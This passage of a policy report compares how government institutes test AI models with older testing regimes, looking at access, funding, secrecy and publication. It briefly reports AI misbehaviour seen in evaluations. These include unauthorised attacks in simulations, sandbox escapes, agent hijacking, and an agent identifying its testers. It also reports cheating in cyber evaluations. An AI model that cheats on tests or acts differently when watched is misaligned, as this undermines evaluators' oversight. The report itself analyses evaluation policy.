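In *Agreements between Industry and Academia on Publication Rights* (2016), Benjamin Kasenda and colleagues examined the protocols of 647 randomised trials with company involvement, which ethics committees in Switzerland, Germany and Canada had approved between 2000 and 2003. Of these, 456 mentioned a publication agreement, and in 393 of those (86%) the company had the right to review or disapprove a paper. Only 39 agreements placed no limits on the researchers.

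The 86% figure would include both a contract like NCI's, under which a company can comment on a paper and briefly delay it, and one that lets a company block a paper completely. It therefore overstates how often companies held a veto.

Readers usually could not find out which kind of contract applied. Kasenda and colleagues traced 268 published trials whose agreements they could read, and 197 of the publications (74%) did not mention the agreement. Some papers suggested that the authors had been free to publish even though the protocol restricted publication. These trials are more than two decades old, and contracts may have improved since.

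### What registration fixed

If a company or university never publishes a trial, outsiders may not know that it took place. Registration therefore requires researchers to announce a trial near its start and state the main outcome they will measure. Leading medical journals began requiring it in 2005. A 2007 US law required sponsors to register most drug trials beyond the earliest phase within 21 days of enrolling the first patient. For many of these trials, sponsors must also post the results on a public website, normally within a year of collecting the last data on the main outcome.

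Registration also makes it harder for researchers to change a trial's main outcome after seeing the results. Kaplan and Irvin looked at 55 large heart disease trials with US public funding in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (2015). They found a significant benefit in 17 of the 30 trials published before 2000, but in only 2 of the 25 published later, when researchers had to register their main outcome in advance. Registration may explain only part of the drop, because heart disease treatments had also improved, which makes further gains harder to find. These trials were publicly funded, so companies are not the only ones who benefit from flexible rules.

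Compliance with the reporting law has been poor. In *Compliance with legal requirement to report clinical trial results on ClinicalTrials.gov* (2020), DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre checked 4,209 trials whose results were due. Only 41% had reported on time, and 64% had reported at all. Companies complied more often than universities and other non-government sponsors, perhaps because they have staff for such paperwork. The law allows fines of thousands of dollars a day, but DeVito and colleagues blamed the poor compliance on a lack of enforcement. Compliance may have improved since 2020.

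Even full compliance would not get anyone to pay for a trial of a drug like dexamethasone, or stop a company from comparing its drug with a weak rival. A register mainly lets outsiders notice a missing result and ask about it. AI testing has no equivalent register; CAISI, for instance, has said how many evaluations it has done but has not listed them. A public entry could state the risk being tested and the start date, and add the model's name once it was on sale, without revealing the test questions.

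## How priority, funding and secrecy affect which risks are tested

The nine cases can be compared on the four terms of access.

| Case | Who gets in, and who goes first | Who pays | What comes out | Who chooses the risks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US agreements and preview | Companies that volunteer; the government before other partners | The government, with computing offered by Anthropic | Little about American models | The government; the preview covers only hacking |
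| UK AISI | Models that developers agree to share | The government | Selected results | AISI |
| Joint tests | Members of the network | The institutes, mainly the leads | Joint reports | Two or three lead institutes |
| EU AI Office | Any model on the EU market, once there are legal grounds | The EU; unclear for computing | No duty to publish | The law and the AI Office |
| Public computing and NIST's platform | Mostly national researchers; the platform takes models in order of arrival | The public, plus company credits | The platform names models and scores | Funders' themes; NIST picks datasets |
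| Independent evaluators | Whoever the developer invites | Developers and donors | Depends on the contract | Evaluator and developer |
| Wind tunnels | Industry first in some, research first in others | Companies at full cost; government projects free | The company owns its results | The customer |
| Crash tests | Mainly best-selling cars | Government, insurers or a sponsor | All ratings | The tester |
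| Drug trial networks | Trials that expert committees rank highest | The public; the company gives the drug | Papers, after a short delay | Researchers and committees |

Almost every tester here depends on someone who can stop or delay its access, tests or publications. Crash testers are exceptions, as are AI institutes when they test models that anyone can download.

### Who goes without when time runs short

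In this invented example, a public facility can run 100 weeks of tests a year and gets requests for 160. Developers want 70 weeks to test new models before launch. Government agencies want 50, mostly to test for hacking and weapons risks. Independent evaluators and universities want 40 for subjects such as emotional reliance on chatbots, languages other than English, and older models that many people still use.

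| Rule | Developers (want 70) | Government (wants 50) | Outside researchers (want 40) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers first, then government | 70 | 30 | 0 |
| Government first, then developers | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| 25 weeks set aside for outside researchers, then government, then developers | 25 | 50 | 25 |

If developers go first, the government loses 20 weeks of testing time that it might have spent on a downloadable foreign model whose maker never asked for a test. Putting the government first takes those weeks from developers instead, and some models then launch untested or late. Outside researchers get no testing time in either case, so Washington and London could settle their argument about who tests first without helping them.

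Setting time aside leaves developers with 45 fewer weeks, and one of the models that launches untested could be the most dangerous of the year. The operator could limit this loss by returning unused reserved weeks to developers and by giving researchers the quiet periods, since researchers seldom have a launch date to meet.

The example also assumes that each group asks about different risks, but a university might want to test for hacking risks, and a developer might worry about emotional reliance. Ranking the risks themselves, as the Senate's testbed bill does, would be more direct. Officials would have to rank them in advance, though, so an unfamiliar risk would probably end up near the bottom.

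No public figures exist to fill in this table for AISI or CAISI.

### Payments, gifts and public money

Whoever pays for a test usually gets the test they want. Payment does little harm if the operator still chooses the product and the method, as Euro NCAP does when a carmaker pays. Charging users the full cost is riskier, because in the wind tunnels it threatened any facility with few customers, however useful its tests were. In AI, the tests most at risk would be those that are expensive to build and have no obvious client. For example, a developer has little commercial reason to pay for an elaborate simulation that might show its agents sabotaging their users.

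Researchers who are given credits can design their own tests but can run them only on certain models, so comparisons between companies are the first tests they have to give up.

Gifts, like control over access, can discourage awkward findings. Adan and colleagues point to this pressure, but it is hard to measure because a researcher who quietly drops an awkward test leaves no record of it.

General public funding is the best of the three at paying for tests that no company has a reason to run, as the dexamethasone case showed. But it doesn't guarantee broad coverage. NHTSA is publicly funded, and its crash-test ratings still don't use a dummy the size of an average woman. Public funding lets officials rather than customers choose which risks are tested, and officials can have narrow interests too.

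### Three kinds of secret

A single test report can contain model secrets, dangerous findings and embarrassing results. Each calls for a different rule.

A developer can fairly ask for a fixed period before publication to remove model secrets, such as how it built its classifiers or trained its model. Drug companies get such a period under the National Cancer Institute's contract. The developer could remove these technical details, but not the model's score.

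The developer and the government should get the full details of dangerous findings, and the public should get a summary. Testers can usually publish a jailbreak once the developer has fixed it, but they may never be able to publish a set of questions that gets a model to give real help with a pathogen.

Embarrassing results, such as safeguards that fail more often than a rival's, have no good claim to secrecy at all.

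A developer can claim that an embarrassing result is too dangerous to publish, arguing, for instance, that criminals could use a poor safeguard score to choose a model. Two American reports from July 2026 suggest that testers can publish such scores without revealing much sensitive detail. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) states that the Chinese model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks, and that it completed a 32-step attack in one of ten attempts. The report does not include attack code. NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that another Chinese model blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than American models did, without listing the questions.

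Nobody can repair the safeguards of a model that people have already downloaded. If it is safe to publish scores showing weaknesses in such models, it is hard to see why the same kind of score should stay secret for a closed model, which its developer can fix for every user. The best closed models are more capable, which is a reason to delay publishing their scores until the weaknesses are fixed.

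The US government has become more secretive. In May 2026 the Commerce Department removed a section of its website about CAISI's agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, and gave no explanation, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* cites unnamed sources in The Wall Street Journal as saying that officials told CAISI in June to pause its public reports while the government carried out Trump's executive order.

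Ted Budd, a Republican senator, then asked the White House to let CAISI resume publishing where possible. In his letter, included in *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (Office of Senator Ted Budd, 2026), he argues that open findings help other researchers and let businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models. CAISI published its GLM-5.2 assessment less than three weeks later, so the pause either was short or did not apply to Chinese models.

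### What the two institutes have published

Judging by their titles and summaries, 30 posts that AISI published between January 2025 and 26 October 2026 report tests of AI systems' abilities, behaviour or safeguards. The count below leaves out software tools, guidance, grants and AISI's trends report, which pools two years of results. A post that covers two subjects appears in both rows.

| Subject | Posts | Examples |
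|---|---|---|
| Loss of control, including sabotage, escape and monitoring | 12 | GPT-6 Astra's unauthorised attacks in simulations |
| Cyber | 9 | Claude Mythos Preview, GPT-5.5 |
| Persuasion, emotional reliance and other influence on people | 4 | Political persuasion, flattery of users |
| Safeguards against misuse | 3 | Universal jailbreaks |
| Fraud, data leaks and data poisoning | 3 | The network's July 2025 agent exercise |
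| Biology and chemistry | 2 | Open models of proteins |
| Languages other than English | 2 | Whether AI systems admit to being AI |
| Bias | 0 | None |

Some of these classifications are debatable. A model that breaks out of a closed test environment shows hacking skill as well as a control problem, and moving two posts about such breakouts to the cyber category would put it at the top of the table. The lower rows depend less on such choices. None of the four posts on influence is mainly about emotional reliance.

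CAISI published five evaluations of named models between September 2025 and July 2026, the last of them jointly with AISI. All five covered Chinese models: two from DeepSeek, two from Moonshot (Kimi K2 Thinking and Kimi K3) and GLM-5.2. NIST has since added GLM-5.3, another Chinese model, to its news list.

All five assessments measured hacking ability. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* also covers security weaknesses and censorship. The GLM-5.2 assessment adds biological safeguards and agent hijacking, in which an attacker's hidden instructions take over an agent. None was mainly about loss of control, persuasion or bias.

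The companies that have agreements with CAISI are all American, but CAISI has not published an evaluation devoted to an American model since December 2024. The public therefore learns most about the models that CAISI could test without an agreement.

### Who tests for social impacts

Many people outside government test AI for bias. In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) examined 186 reports that developers issued with their models and 248 later sources, most of which were produced entirely by outsiders. They looked for evaluations of seven subjects: bias, sensitive content, unequal performance between groups, environmental costs, privacy, financial costs, and the working conditions of people who label data or moderate content. A score of 0 meant that a report did not evaluate the subject, and 3 meant that it gave enough detail for a reader to understand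 the evaluation.

Developers' reports scored an average of 0.77 and outside evaluations 2.64. The researchers' search method probably exaggerates this gap. They searched for outside studies by subject, so each study had something to score, whereas a developer's report got a zero for every subject it skipped. The scores also measure how much detail a report gives, not how good the test was.

Outsiders cover bias and sensitive content well, because anyone with access to the public model can test for them. They can do much less on energy use or moderators' working conditions, where only the developer has the data. Just 8% of developers' reports mentioned moderators' work. Developers' reporting on environmental impact also fell sharply after the third quarter of 2023, even though earlier reports had shown that it was possible. One company employee told Reuel and colleagues that, in the current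 political climate, bias was "something we downplay".

The researchers left out reports by AISI, METR and Apollo Research because those covered other subjects, such as biological risks. So there are two groups of testers with little overlap. Government institutes get early access and concentrate on security and control, while academics study social effects, usually after release. Both groups could miss a harm that has little to do with national security but requires early access to test for. For example, a new voice feature might make lonely users dependent on a chatbot, and ideally someone would test it before millions of people had it.

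### What unpublished tests hide

The number of publications differs from the number of tests, probably most for biology and chemistry. AISI's test suites cover chemical and biological misuse, yet both of its posts in that row are about specialised biological tools rather than general models such as Claude or GPT. Chemical weapons are part of CAISI's job, and in October 2026 the company Scale published DualChem, a chemistry benchmark made in partnership with CAISI, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). But chemical weapons do not appear in the main findings of CAISI's five evaluations.

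The low number for biology and chemistry therefore probably reflects secrecy, while the zero for bias probably reflects a real lack of tests. More test time would help with bias, but it wouldn't tell readers what the institutes have already found out about biology.

Some unpublished tests would have been safe to reveal. In July 2026, AISI published its first comparison of hacking ability in open and closed models, and disclosed that it had already measured the gap between them in internal evaluations of open models released between January and September 2025. Those models were free to download, so AISI had no developer's secrets to protect. NIST announced that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026. CAISI had published only about five reports on named models by then, including its two joint reports from 2024.

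Unpublished test results can still help developers fix flaws. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit AISI with finding dozens of vulnerabilities through pre-deployment tests. But if a government doesn't publish its score, outsiders can't use it to check a company's figure. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) examined more than 100,000 published results in *Evaluation Cards* and found that 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs had a score from only one party. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their results differed by more than the researchers' 5% threshold in about half the cases.

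### Does mandate matter more than access?

A rival explanation is that institutes test what politicians ask for and what their own staff know how to test, and that access terms hardly matter.

Much of the evidence is consistent with priorities affecting which risks are tested. Testing for bias needs no special access, but AISI published nothing on it, and when the British government renamed the institute in February 2025, it said that bias would not be a focus. CAISI's current mandate, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, is to concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". CAISI could have tested the downloadable Chinese models for almost any risk, but hacking was the only one it measured every time. Expertise also matters. All four of AISI's posts on influence are labelled as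 the work of its Human Influence team, and without that team AISI might have published nothing on the subject.

Two episodes are harder to explain this way. The first is the difference between CAISI's two assessments in July 2026. GLM-5.2 was available to download from the day of its release, and CAISI finished its assessment 22 days later, covering general ability, hacking, biological safeguards and hijacking. The Kimi K3 assessment came out a week after that model's release and before the planned release of its weights. Because of how Moonshot hosted the model, CAISI and AISI ran only a selection of cyber tests. CAISI's mandate was the same for both assessments, and its staff probably changed little within the month. Time and access to the weights differed, and the second assessment covered a narrower range of risks. This is only one pair of models, and the Kimi K3 report was explicitly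 preliminary.

The other episode concerns censorship. In its AI Action Plan, the administration told CAISI to study whether Chinese models follow Communist Party talking points, and to publish evaluations "as appropriate". In August 2026 Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, wrote to the Commerce Department about reports that CAISI had stopped publishing such results. If Khanna (2026) is right, CAISI stopped even though it had both the mandate and the models. It may have run the tests and kept the results private, or it may have dropped the tests. CAISI had also lost two directors in four months, so disorganisation could be part of the reason.

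An institute's mandate and expertise probably determine which risks it considers, while access terms seem to affect how many of those risks it can test in a new model, how thoroughly it can test them, and how much others learn about the testing. AISI's loss of access to Mythos 5.1 is consistent with this, since it changed which model AISI could test before release but not which risks AISI cared about.

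Comparing the risks that one institute tests in downloadable models with those it tests in closed ones would provide better evidence. If the two lists matched, the institute's mandate would be the better explanation for which risks it tests. If the list for closed models were consistently shorter, access would be the better explanation. A developer could also give AISI 20 working days with a model instead of four. If AISI used the extra time to test new risks, short access had limited which risks it tested. If it only ran more cyber tests, its priorities or staffing had been the limit. Seeing what an institute tests after its mandate changes but its access stays the same would be just as useful. All of these comparisons need a list of tests that includes the unpublished ones.

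### Where the older cases stop being a guide

AI models change much more after a test than cars or drugs do. A new Mythos model comes out every ten to twelve weeks, so a test of 20 working days takes up at least a third of the time between releases. A developer can also change a classifier overnight. NHTSA carries a car's rating over to the next model year if the car has changed little. An AI tester could do the same only if someone first defined what counts as a small change, and even a little extra training can matter.

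Drug trials are the closest precedent for pre-release tests that need the developer's help, but the law requires drug trials. A company generally can't sell a new drug without trial evidence, whereas a developer in the United States or Britain can launch a model that no outsider has tested. Aircraft makers shared public wind tunnels because building their own was so expensive, but leading AI developers already have enormous computing power, so priority access or a low fee is a weak incentive for them. A public tester has to offer something they lack, such as classified knowledge of weapons, a range as hard as Zero Energy, or a verdict that customers trust.

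The precedents for full publication apply only partly to AI testing, because the details of a jailbreak can help attackers. They are still a reasonable guide for dates, model names, the number of tests and most scores, which are much safer to release.

The last difference is that a model may work out that it is being tested. In April 2026 AISI described putting OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, in a closed environment on its research platform. Despite AISI's countermeasures, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred the identity of one of its human operators and pieced together a timeline of some of its research. In July AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Carmakers design cars to do well in known tests, but a car can't recognise a crash barrier and behave differently. AI testers therefore have a reason for secrecy that the older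 operators never had. If they publish exactly how a test environment works, that description could end up in the next model's training data.
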